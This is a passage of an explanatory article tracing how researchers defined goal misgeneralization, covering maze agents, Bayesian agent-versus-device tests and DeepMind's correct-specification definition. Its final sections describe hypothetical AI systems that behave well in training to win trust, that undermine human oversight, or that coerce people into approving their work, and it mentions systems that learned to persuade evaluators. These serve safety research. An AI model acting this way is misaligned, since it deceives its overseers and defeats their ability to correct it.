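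One researcher on the ICML paper, by contrast, would count only the second case as goal misgeneralization. If the first AI was rewarded for making people happy and does so by unwanted means, it is still doing well on its training objective, so the problem is a misspecified reward. This is the score test from 2021, and it runs into the difficulty that the training-only view exposed, which is that no training episode determines how a reward for happiness would score drugged prisoners. Another commenter made nearly the same point, noting that the classification seems to depend on whether the prisoners really are happy.

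The ICML researcher conceded this, calling it "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution. The researcher also thought the definition compared two mismatched things, because a reward function covers only the states of the training environment, while an agent with its own model of the world might have goals about things outside that environment. But the researcher knew of no alternative with smaller flaws.

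Some readers rejected the contrast between Soares's two AIs. One reader thought that having a single wrong goal differs only in degree from having a thousand small ones, and that what counts as "one clean goal" depends on the concepts an observer uses to describe it. Experiments on maze agents can't settle that philosophical point, but they show how well a single goal describes the agents' behavior.

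### Several goals in one maze network

Mini and colleagues could usually predict whether their network would steer the mouse to the cheese, but guessing "cheese" every time would already have been right in most of the mazes. Their predictions, based on three distances, avoided a little over a third of the errors that guess would have made. They tested the predictions by repeatedly fitting a statistical model on 80 percent of the mazes and applying it to the rest. The result supports their view that features of the maze help determine where the mouse goes, but the predictions were still wrong in more than one maze in six. In some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner.

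Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese still helped predict where the mouse went after they allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. If the mouse simply weighed the cheese against the length of the walk, cheese just behind a wall should attract it no more than cheese farther away that takes as many steps to reach. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it. But the mouse may always want cheese and judge routes badly, in which case the behaviour would reflect a bias, not a change of goal. The statistics on where the mouse went are consistent with both explanations.

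The researchers also changed the network from the inside, replacing the values of the eleven channels that seemed to track the cheese with values from a different maze. At the point where the routes split, the mouse's most likely move changed in 11 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's location, although they seem to carry some other information as well, since the move sometimes changed even when the location was the same.

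The edits that redirected the mouse by changing a single value are better evidence that goals can be separated from capabilities than any video of the unaltered agent. The mouse headed for a different place but could still find a route, so the network must store something about where to go at least partly separately from how to get there.

The separation was incomplete. Mini and colleagues measured the probability that the mouse would take the direct path to each square, adjusted for the path's length. In small mazes the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find. Squares far from the route to the upper right corner were harder to steer the mouse to, which suggests that the corner still influenced the mouse during the edits.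 They identified circuits for the cheese goal but don't report a matching set for the corner.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied the same kind of switching in a simple environment where the agent gets explicit signals for some goals but not others. They found that agents generally pursue a mixture of the possible goals, and that the choice is often inexplicable. They tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment act as an unintended instruction about which goal to pursue. Krueger also co-wrote the ICML paper, whose definition refers to a single proxy. If the instruction lies in features nobody has identified, the single goal an observer attributes to the agent only reflects which features were common in the test.

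### Scoring what an agent prefers

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), the largest experiment on the question so far, replaces the single goal with a ranking. Brown and Young used PPO to train agents in small mazes, each containing a target object in one of three colours and four shapes, which made 12 possible targets. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and each step that didn't reach it gave −0.1. They first trained 12 agents on one target each, then trained eight copies of each agent, every one on a different new target, which made 108 agents in all. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

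For the tests, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. They added one new colour and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran every agent 100 times on each pair. Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, so their choices could have followed no consistent pattern.

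To test for order in them, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The 24 scores then have to account for 276 pairs. This can easily fail. If an agent usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores could fit. When Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the data, these correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs.

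By Dennett's standard, ascribing preferences to the agents succeeds, because the scores predict choices that were not used to fit them. But these preferences form a graded ranking of many objects, not a single R′ such as "reach yellow things". The ranking is also based on an average over 100 mazes for each pair, so it could be stable and coherent even if an agent goes for whichever object is closer in some mazes, as the cheese network partly does.

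The ranking reflected the whole course of training. Agents continued to value features of their first target after the second stage, even when the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and the second target's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had seen with the yellow gem and the red line. Brown and Young attribute their result to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, the image-processing networks they used. They trained each agent with only one random seed, so they couldn't measure the variation among otherwise identical agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

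To predict rankings from training histories, Brown and Young represent an agent's values by ten numbers, one for each feature used in the model. An object's value is the weighted sum for its features. In the idealized version, each training stage moves the value of the target to a fixed level, 1/τ, and spreads the change over the features according to how readily the network learns them. In symbols, if φ describes the target's features, S holds the learning strengths and w₀ is the set of numbers before the stage, then afterwards

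w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

A simplified example shows how this produces the effects above. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero, and 1/τ is 1. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring.

| Feature | After the red cross | After the red ring as well | If trained on the red ring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
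| Ring | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the second stage begins, the red ring is already worth 0.50 because it is red, so training adds only 0.50, split between "red" and "ring". The value of "cross" doesn't change. The agent then values a red cross at 1.25 and a red ring at 1.00, so it would tend to choose the first stage's target over the second's.

The fitted model has 57 parameters shared by all agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. Brown and Young tested it on 298 agents, including 190 whose mazes had also contained an unrewarded object in at least one stage of training. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that considered only the last stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order seems to matter less than the example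 might suggest.

The 2021 definition measures failure against a single reward R, which makes it harder to apply to an agent trained in stages. Suppose an agent has learned to reach red crosses and then red rings, and goes for the cross when it sees both. It has capably pursued the wrong objective if R is the second reward, but not if R is the first. Someone has to decide which reward counts, or judge the agent by what its designers now want.

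The circularity argument also applies to how the model handles incapacity. Brown and Young treat an episode in which the agent reaches neither object as a choice of a third option, "nothing", with a fixed value of zero. An agent that gets lost on the way to an object it values can therefore produce the same data as an agent with no interest in either object, and the model assigns both a weak preference for the objects. This matters little if the agents can solve nearly all the mazes, but in a test that also made navigation harder, a loss of skill would appear as a change in values.

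## June 2022: the ICML paper renames the failure and formalizes it

Koch, Langosco and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on arXiv on 28 May 2021 and a revision on 8 June. Both used the old name. On 23 June 2022 a rewritten version, titled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them on the same arXiv record, and ICML met in Baltimore the following month. arXiv keeps old versions but shows the newest by default, so a reader who follows a 2021 citation will probably arrive at the 2022 text, which has the new name and a formal definition that Koch, Langosco and colleagues had deliberately left out in 2021.

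### Who changed what

The arXiv version takes the new term from Shah and colleagues "to avoid confusion with reward misspecification" and credits Shah with proposing it. Their DeepMind paper did not become public until 4 October 2022, so the reference list gives it as forthcoming. The old name could cause that confusion because "objective" can mean either the reward that designers write or the goal that a trained system seems to have. "Goal" refers more clearly to the second meaning.

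In the conference proceedings version, Langosco and colleagues use the new name but don't say where it came from. They thank Shah and Hubinger only for guidance and feedback. They explain in a footnote that "goal" refers to goal-directed behaviour in general, not just to the goal states that some reinforcement learning problems contain.

The list of authors changed too. Le, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, is not on it. David Krueger of the University of Cambridge joined after the first preprint. He proposed the formal definition and the experiment that varied where the cheese could appear, and he did much of the writing. Laurent Orseau tested the definition in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares, following a specification by Langosco and Krueger. He joined after ICML's deadline for adding authors, so the paper's official record lists only the other five authors. The proceedings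 text describes his contributions as "worthy of authorship", and both the arXiv version and the conference slides list him as an author.

Both 2022 versions contain the definition, the gridworld test and two experiments on the internals of the CoinRun agent. The paper's own abstract includes the claim to have formalized the difference between capability and goal failures, but the abstract on the proceedings website omits it. The appendix in both versions shows signs of the rewriting. It still uses the labels "OR Failure" and "CR Failure", for objective and capability robustness, and a section on very advanced systems breaks off after the claim that "all reward functions are unidentifiable" for them, before giving an argument.

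### Agents and devices

The 2021 definition requires an agent to "appear" to optimize something, which leaves the decision largely to the judgement of whoever watches the videos. Krueger's idea was to replace that judgement with a calculation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already put Dennett's stances into mathematical form. It describes a system either as a device, by specifying its output for each input, or as an agent, by specifying the function it optimizes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability that the system is an agent, using only its behaviour.

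Langosco and colleagues say that the reward-result gap described by Leike and colleagues doesn't allow for agents that don't seem to be optimizing anything. The ICML paper's definition covers these agents by leaving room for devices.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also explains why it studies the failure in reinforcement learning. In that setting, capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. Image classifiers have no such division. For example, researchers have argued over whether adversarial examples (images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them) reveal bugs in the classifier or features it has correctly learned to use.

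The calculation starts from a trajectory, written τ, which is the record of one run. The observer needs four ingredients:

- η_agt(R), a prior probability for each objective R that an agent might have;
- η_dev(d), a prior probability for each device d;
- p_agt(τ | R), the probability that an agent with objective R would produce τ;
- p_dev(τ | d), the probability that device d would produce τ.

Averaging over all objectives gives the agent mixture, and averaging over all devices gives the device mixture:

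p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The agent mixture is the probability that a goal-directed system, whose goal the observer doesn't know, would produce this run, and the device mixture is the probability that a system without a goal would produce it.

A small example shows why averaging helps. Suppose a system on a grid of 100 squares can move in four directions or stay put. If it is an agent, it always takes the one shortest route to its goal, and each square is equally likely to be the goal. If it is a device, it follows a fixed table with one of the five options for each square, and all tables are equally likely. The system makes ten moves across ten different squares, along the shortest route to some square. At least one goal in 100 would produce that run, but only one table in 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, would. The agent mixture is therefore nearly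 100,000 times larger than the device mixture. Each further move along the route divides the device mixture by five, while the agent mixture never falls below 1 in 100.

Dennett's lectern, by contrast, is better described as a device. It stays on its square for the whole run, which one in five device tables would produce but only one in 100 goals would. The device mixture therefore assigns this behavior 20 times as much probability as the goal mixture does, however long the observer watches. One can always invent an objective that fits the lectern perfectly, but the prior probability is divided among all the possible objectives.

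### Definition 2.1

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it meets two conditions in the test environment:

1. Its test reward is low.
2. p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average for the trajectories it produces there.

Comparing the mixtures directly amounts to assuming that agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, then checking whether the behaviour makes "agent" the more probable description. The condition depends only on the policy's behaviour, so it applies with or without mesa-optimization. Langosco and colleagues add that a mesa-optimizer could cause problems without goal misgeneralization, for instance if a prediction system pursued the correct objective by making self-fulfilling prophecies.

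People can apply the definition without proposing a particular R′, which removes one source of disagreement. However, it still has no threshold for "low" reward, and it leaves out part of Langosco and colleagues' informal definition, which requires the agent to get low reward because it capably pursues a *different* objective. The formal definition requires only low reward and goal-directed behaviour. Suppose a maze agent has learned to go to the cheese, as intended, and someone tests it in mazes so large that it usually runs out of time. It heads efficiently for the cheese but gets little reward, so it seems to meet both conditions even though it has the right goal.

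To exclude this agent, an observer has to work out which goal it is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues give the formula for that as well, although they don't make it part of the definition:

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) p(R)

The posterior over behavioural objectives gives the probability of each objective after the observer has seen the run. In an idealized version of CoinRun with three candidates (reach the coin, reach the end wall, keep moving right) and equal priors, each starts at one third. Ordinary training levels don't change these probabilities, because all three objectives predict the same runs. When the agent ignores a coin that someone has moved, the probability of "reach the coin" drops to nearly zero and the other two rise to about one half. Only a level where moving right doesn't lead to the end wall can distinguish those two.

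All of this depends on p(τ | R), the model of how an agent with a given goal behaves. Langosco and colleagues mention the maximum-entropy model as a popular choice:

p(τ | R) ∝ exp(R(τ))

Here R(τ) is the total reward along the run. The agent is more likely to produce runs with higher reward but can still make mistakes, so the model avoids the assumption of perfect optimality, under which every mistake looked deliberate. But how many mistakes it allows depends on the scale of the reward. A run that collects a coin is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as an otherwise identical run that doesn't if the coin is worth 10, but only about 2.7 times as likely if it is worth 1. The best policy is the same in both cases, but running past the coin is far stronger evidence against coin-seeking when the coin is worth 10.

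Langosco et al. also suggest training an agent to maximize R with a reinforcement learning algorithm and recording how it behaves. They point out that this would usually take too much computation. It also requires choosing an algorithm and a network, and choosing the training levels carefully. If a researcher trained the comparison agents on levels with the coin always at the right, agents rewarded for coins would run past a coin placed elsewhere, and the calculation would count running past coins as typical of a coin-seeker.

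### The gridworld test

The test that Orseau ran uses neither of these models. Following the 2018 method, it assumes that an agent takes the best move towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and a random move with probability ε. Since nobody knows how error-prone the agent is, the calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1:

p_agt(τ | R) = ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

The grid is 20 by 20. Every accessible square is a possible goal, as is the square the designers intend for that run, and all have equal prior probability. Devices make random moves in the same way as agents, but a device observes only what is directly ahead of it (an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal) and has a fixed response to each.

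Langosco and colleagues did not train any networks for this test. They wrote rules to generate four types of run, each from a random starting square:

- *In-distribution*: the shortest path to a fixed goal square.
- *Goal misgeneralization*: the shortest path to that same square after the goal has moved elsewhere.
- *Capability failure*: random moves for 50 steps, imitating a policy that has memorized one route. If the run happens to cross that route, it follows it to the goal.
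- *Robust*: the shortest path to the goal, wherever it is.

The table below shows their results, with an added column for whether each type of run reaches the intended goal. Because the probabilities are very small, the table gives their negative logarithms. A lower number means the mixture explains the run better.

| Type of run | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" | Reaches the intended goal? |
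|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 | Only by chance |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 | Only if it crosses the old route |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 | Yes |

With equal priors, the probability of "agent" follows from the two logarithms:

p(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(A − D))

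where A is −log p_agt(τ) and D is −log p_dev(τ). For goal misgeneralization, A − D is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9. The agent mixture is therefore e¹⁵·⁹, or about 8 million, times larger than the device mixture, and the probability is closer to 1 than the printed 0.9999 suggests.

For the capability failure, A − D is 72 − 69 = 3, which gives 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.047. The printed figure is 0.0674. Rounding can account for the gap, because the paper gives both logarithms as whole numbers. A difference of about 2.63 gives 0.0674, and values such as 71.70 and 69.07 differ by that much and round to 72 and 69.

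These two numbers also show that the decision was close. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, so neither mixture fits the random runs much better than pure chance does. Both families include systems that move entirely at random, because ε can be as high as 1, so the agent mixture can't fit much worse than the device mixture. An observer who initially thought agents were more than about 14 times as likely as devices would have classified the random runs as an agent's. No reasonable starting opinion would change the result for the other three types.

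The robust runs count as goal-directed just as clearly as the misgeneralizing ones, as they should, because in both the agent goes straight to a particular square. The mixtures show that the agent is pursuing some goal, but telling whether that goal is the wrong one still depends entirely on the reward, as it did in 2021.

The test covers only the kind of incompetence that is easiest to recognize. Capability failures in CoinRun included getting stuck, and a stuck policy doesn't move at random. On this grid, a policy that walked to a corner and stayed there would look much like an agent whose goal was the corner. An observer can avoid this confusion by giving corners a low prior probability as goals, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because behaviour alone can't justify that choice. Under the formal definition, the observer at least has to state the extra assumption explicitly.

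### Two proxies in one agent

The definition treats a policy as having one behavioural objective, or at least a probability distribution over possible objectives. All the game experiments used PPO, an algorithm that trains two components together. The actor is the policy, which chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues wanted to know whether the CoinRun agent failed because the critic assigned high value to the wrong thing and the actor followed it, because the critic was right and the actor departed from it, or because both had gone wrong.

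Langosco and colleagues first measured the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or in the middle, and the coin had no significant effect at any stage. They also mapped which parts of the image influenced the estimate. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but the maps were hard to read, and the researchers accept that the coin might still have had some importance.

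They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training. The actor kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, whereas an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. They conclude that the critic had learned "move to the wall" and the actor "move right", and they call the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

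The actor and the critic disagreed even though both are small networks on top of a shared network that does most of their image processing. Langosco and colleagues infer that the two have different inductive biases. They also conclude that an actor could pursue the wrong objective even if its critic had learned to value situations correctly. In that case, checking or improving the critic would not be enough.

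It is less clear that the critic has a goal at all. It forecasts reward, and during training a position beside the wall did mean that a reward was imminent. Passing through the wall also put both components in situations that never occurred in training, because episodes used to end at the coin. But the experiment settles which of two descriptions better fits the agent's behaviour. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted, every time, that the agent would stop at the wall.

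Definition 2.1 refers only to trajectories, which only the actor produces, so by this definition the agent's goal is to move right. That is the sensible choice for predicting what a finished agent will do, since it runs without the critic. If developers kept training the agent after the shift, the critic's estimates would influence what it learned next, and a description of the actor alone would omit that influence.

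### Choosing the priors

Langosco and colleagues call their definition "practically limited" because it is hard to choose a useful prior over objectives and the computation soon becomes intractable in large, complex environments. They did not calculate the mixtures for any of their trained game-playing agents. Instead, they classified those cases by watching what the agents did and how they scored, much as in the 2021 paper. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive. A group of agents with different goals, for example, fits neither description well. Shah and colleagues criticized this definition in October 2022 and wrote their own.

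Faster computers would help with the calculation but not with the choice of priors. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which develops a related Bayesian test, sets out two ways to weight the possible utility functions, the functions that agents might be optimizing. One is to weight them all equally. The other is to give a function u the weight

w_u = 2^(−λ l(u))

where l(u) is the length of its description in some programming language and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, each extra bit of description halves the weight, so a goal that takes ten more bits to describe starts out about 1,000 times less probable. The lengths depend on the language, however. "Go to the cheese" is short in a language with a word for cheese and long in one that only has coordinates, where "go to the upper right corner" is much easier to express.

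The choice of devices matters in the same way. The gridworld devices didn't receive their position as input, so none could head reliably for a fixed square. If an observer allowed devices that did, as in the 100-square example, some would reproduce the misgeneralizing runs exactly. The agent description could still come out as more probable, but only because the prior over devices spreads its weight over so many other tables. An observer who gave extra weight to tables that lead to one place could bring the two mixtures much closer together.

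Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency has to be relative to a frame of reference, so this kind of dependence is unavoidable. Orseau and his co-authors conceded something similar in 2018 when they subtitled their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency". If Abel and colleagues are right, two observers could agree on everything a policy did and on its low score, yet disagree on whether it had misgeneralized a goal or lost its capabilities. They would need very strange priors to disagree about an agent that clears every obstacle on its way past a coin, but reasonable priors might be enough for them to disagree about the keys-and-chests agent that tried to reach its own inventory.

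### The "intended objective"

Langosco and colleagues write the training reward as

R : S × A × S → ℝ

The reward function assigns a number to every step from one valid state to another through a valid action. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" calls this function the intended objective. This assumes that the reward has a value in every situation the agent might meet in the test, which isn't true of the maze with the yellow gem and the red line.

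It also assumes that whatever the function rewards is what the designers want. Langosco and colleagues note that a designer may instead specify a reward that is itself a proxy, and that the result can resemble goal misgeneralization. Calling such a reward the "intended objective" is wrong and brings back some of the confusion that the new term was meant to prevent. The arXiv version goes further than the proceedings text, using "intended objective" in two places where the proceedings have "the reward" or "the true reward".

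In CoinRun, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the far right would produce the same agent, but whether that agent meets Definition 2.1 depends on which reward the designers wrote. If they had written the reward for the coin, the agent's test score would be low and its behavior would count as goal misgeneralization. If they had written the reward for the far right, its score would be high and its behavior would not count as a failure, although designers who wanted coins would be equally disappointed.

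## October 2022: DeepMind's definition and the correct-specification condition

Shah and colleagues emphasize that designers can give a system accurate feedback throughout training and still end up with one that pursues the wrong goal, a point neither earlier definition depends on. Their definition involves no probabilities. To decide whether a model lacks a skill or is using it for the wrong goal, they ask what the model could quickly learn to do.

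### Two models with the same training score

The definition starts from ordinary machine learning. Training chooses one function f_θ from a large family, such as all the functions a neural network of a certain shape can compute. The function turns an input x into an output y, for example a picture into a label or an agent's observations into its next action. The parameters θ (the weights of a neural network) determine the function. A scoring function s rates each f_θ on the training data, D_train, and training searches for parameters with a high score. In reinforcement learning, s comes from the reward function, but it can also be the share of correct labels or a rating from human judges.

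A model can generalize badly when two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, meet these conditions:

- s(f_θ₁, D_train) and s(f_θ₂, D_train) are both high;
- f_θ₁(x) ≠ f_θ₂(x) for some input x in the test data, D_test.

Both settings get the same training score, so the one that training finds depends on inductive biases and on chance, such as the network's random starting weights.

Shah and colleagues give a small example of an assistant that learns to book flights. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its stops and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest score. The weights [−1, −5, −3] describe a traveller who dislikes expense, stops and night flights, while [1, −5, 2] describe one who dislikes stops but prefers expensive flights and night flights. Both sets of weights satisfy the constraints from the training data.

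A made-up example shows how such different weights can agree. Suppose every training choice is between a non-stop flight and a one-stop flight, their costs differ by less than 2, and the traveller always takes the non-stop one. The penalty of 5 for a stop then outweighs everything else under both sets of weights. In the test, both flights are non-stop.

| Choice | Flight | Score with [−1, −5, −3] | Score with [1, −5, 2] |
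|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Non-stop, night, cost 5 | −8 | 7 |
| Training | One stop, day, cost 4 | −9 | −1 |
| Test | Non-stop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Test | Non-stop, night, cost 8 | −11 | 10 |

Both assistants pick the non-stop flight in training. In the test, the first books the cheap day flight and the second books the expensive night flight. The traveller's answers were all correct, but none of them showed what she prefers when stops aren't a factor. A single choice between two non-stop flights could have ruled out the second set of weights.

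*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a stricter version of this idea for agents. Let U be the utility function that training optimizes and Ũ a different one. The two are ambiguous on the training situations if, in each, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. They are substantially divergent if, in some other situation, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. Suppose both conditions hold and training may produce any robustly capable agent that optimizes U in the training situations. Then it may produce one that pursues Ũ everywhere and fails on U in the new situation. In the proof, this agent has a correct model of how its world works, so its only defect is its utility function. Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, this result shows that training could produce such an agent, but not how likely that is.

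### What a model can do and what it does

Everything so far also applies to models that simply become useless outside training. To separate those from models with a wrong goal, Shah and colleagues provisionally define what it means for a model to be capable of a task. A model is capable of task X in setting Y if someone can quickly tune it to do X well in Y, compared with learning X from scratch. Tuning can mean rewriting the prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data.

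They adapted it from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on Codex, an early code-writing model. The OpenAI researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, sometimes placing three solved problems in front of each one. When those solutions contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code despite the earlier bugs helped only a little. Since the same model did better after correct examples, the researchers concluded that it was capable of better code than it wrote after buggy ones. They thought the unfamiliarity of the buggy examples was unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the GitHub code Codex had learned from contains plenty of similar mistakes.

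The OpenAI researchers also required that a model be able to tell when the user wants one output rather than the other, while Shah and colleagues asked only whether the model could achieve the intended goal.

DeepMind's definition of goals builds on its definition of capabilities. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the model does the corresponding task well there without any further tuning. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want anything. A train goal is consistent with the model's behaviour in training, and a test goal is consistent with its behaviour in the test. A model can have several of each. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both train goals of the original CoinRun agent, but only "reach the end of the level" is also a test goal when someone moves the coin.

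Goal misgeneralization then occurs if three things are true in the test setting:

1. The model is capable of achieving the intended goal, which Shah and colleagues take from the scoring function s.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with that goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal, which they call the misgeneralized goal.

Shah and colleagues claim that their definition has two advantages over Definition 2.1 in the ICML paper. One is that it applies to any learning system, not only to reinforcement learning, because the tuning test can also separate capabilities from goals in a classifier or a language model.

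The other advantage is that condition 1 excludes a case that Definition 2.1 includes, in which the agent heads efficiently for the cheese but runs out of time. If the time limit makes the cheese unreachable, no tuning would help that agent, so under DeepMind's definition it has a capability problem.

Condition 3 excludes very little by itself, because even Dennett's lectern behaves consistently with some goal. The definition has no equivalent of the priors that Langosco and colleagues used to discount such goals. Condition 1 does exclude the lectern, because nobody can quickly tune it to do anything else. What the definition excludes therefore depends heavily on the tuning test, but Shah and colleagues set no thresholds for "quickly" or "well".

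Later experimenters have also used simpler checks. To confirm that low scores came from a proxy goal rather than incompetence, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how well their agents did on the proxy, which they never used in training. They also tested the agents in levels where the proxy and the reward agree. In their version of keys and chests, the proxy was hard to define, so they counted the keys an agent was carrying. The levels that could reveal a wrong goal had at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys was probably collecting too many. These checks show that an agent kept the skills it needs for the proxy, which can differ from the skills it needs for the intended goal, as DeepMind's condition 1 requires.

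### Where correctness enters

According to the abstract, goal misgeneralization can happen "even when the specification is correct", and the introduction refers to correct feedback during training. But the three conditions define the intended goal by s and don't require s to match what the designers wanted. If s is wrong, a model can fail by the standard of s while doing what its designers wanted.

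The emphasis on correctness may have come late. In March 2022, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, by DeepMind's Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, cited the forthcoming paper as "Objective misgeneralization: A consequential robustness failure". By October, the forthcoming paper's subtitle had changed to one about specifications.

The wording "even when" also allows the failure to occur with a flawed specification, but Shah and colleagues use correctness to distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming. In specification gaming, the feedback is incorrect, meaning it rewards bad behaviour on some of the training data. For example, the CoastRunners boat received points during training for going in circles. In a newer example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human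 evaluators but no better at answering correctly. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is underspecified, meaning it is right about everything the model did in training but leaves open what the model should do elsewhere. The traveller's choices of flight were underspecified in this sense.

The feedback has to be correct only on the training data, the standard Koch and Langosco had credited to Shah in 2021. Designers should therefore repair the feedback if it rewarded something bad, and otherwise train the model in more varied situations or change its inductive biases.

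Shah and colleagues also describe the contrast using three objectives:

- The ideal objective is the good behaviour that the designers have in mind.
- The design objective is the one they actually use to build the system.
- The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does.

A gap between the ideal and design objectives leads to specification gaming, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralization. This distinction is easy to apply in CoinRun because the designers wrote a reward for exactly what they wanted.

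The correct-specification condition is harder to apply when people supply the feedback. Imagine an AI system that proposes changes to a company's software and earns a reward when programmers accept them. During training, the programmers accept the useful changes and never make a mistake, so the training data are the same whether the design objective was "make changes that a programmer would judge useful" or "make changes that a programmer accepts". Once deployed, the system imprisons people and forces them to spend all day accepting worthless changes. If the design objective was the first, the system's revealed objective has departed from it. If it was the second, the system is achieving it perfectly and the designers chose the wrong objective.

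More than ten full-time alignment researchers considered this scenario in an informal quiz, and most blamed the training objective. They then heard a second version, in which the system had noticed that it was in training and had written useful changes only to win the programmers' trust. Nearly all then blamed the learned system, although the second version only adds detail to the first. Under the training-only standard, the answer is the same both times, because the programmers rewarded only useful changes.

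Even that standard depends on what counts as good feedback, which could mean rewarding any good output or only those the system chose for good reasons. If the reasons matter, the programmers in the second version gave bad feedback whenever they approved a useful change that the system made to deceive them.

DeepMind's blog post, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), uses the more lenient standard. It compares two hypothetical advanced systems. One does what its designers intend. The other has an undesired goal but is smart enough to know that its designers would penalize it for acting on that goal, so it behaves well in training. Since the two behave identically in training, it could produce either, "even with a specification that only rewards intended behaviour". Shah and colleagues expect that the deceptive system would try to undermine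 human oversight to pursue its goal. On this account, a specification can be correct even if it gives designers no way to tell the two systems apart.

### An agent that follows the wrong partner

The DeepMind paper opens with an example from a project that had a different purpose. Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn a route by watching someone else and then repeat it alone. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape, visiting coloured spheres in an order it isn't told. Five spheres allow 24 circuits, and the best two follow the same route in opposite directions. The agent gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. In training, a scripted expert walks one of these two best circuits and sometimes disappears from view.

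To measure how much an agent learned from the expert, they calculated

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ (A_half − A_solo) / E

E is the expert's score. The three values of A are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout (A_full), for the first half only (A_half) and not at all (A_solo). An agent that can only follow gets about 0.75, because it matches the expert's full score when the expert stays, gets half of it when the expert leaves midway, and gets nothing alone. An agent that follows and then remembers what the expert showed it gets about 1. With four spheres and no obstacles, the finished agent got 0.85 on tasks it hadn't trained on. In a separate test of 1,000 trials, every circuit it completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

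The agent followed bad demonstrations just as closely. When the bot switched to a wrong route halfway through, the agent switched too, and when the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then vanished, the agent kept repeating that route. For the October paper, Shah and colleagues paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a very bad order. The agent followed the anti-expert and did far worse than a policy that moves at random. The agent receives its own reward as an input, so in principle it could have detected that it was going to the wrong places.

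When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's observations upside down, it got stuck in one part of the map, which they call a capability failure. The agent following the anti-expert, by contrast, still crosses the terrain and enters one sphere after another.

But to meet condition 1, the agent must be able to visit the spheres in the right order, as well as cross the terrain, in this setting, where nobody shows it the order. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that their agent couldn't solve the task when the bot was absent from the start. By itself, that result suggests that the agent never learned to find the order.

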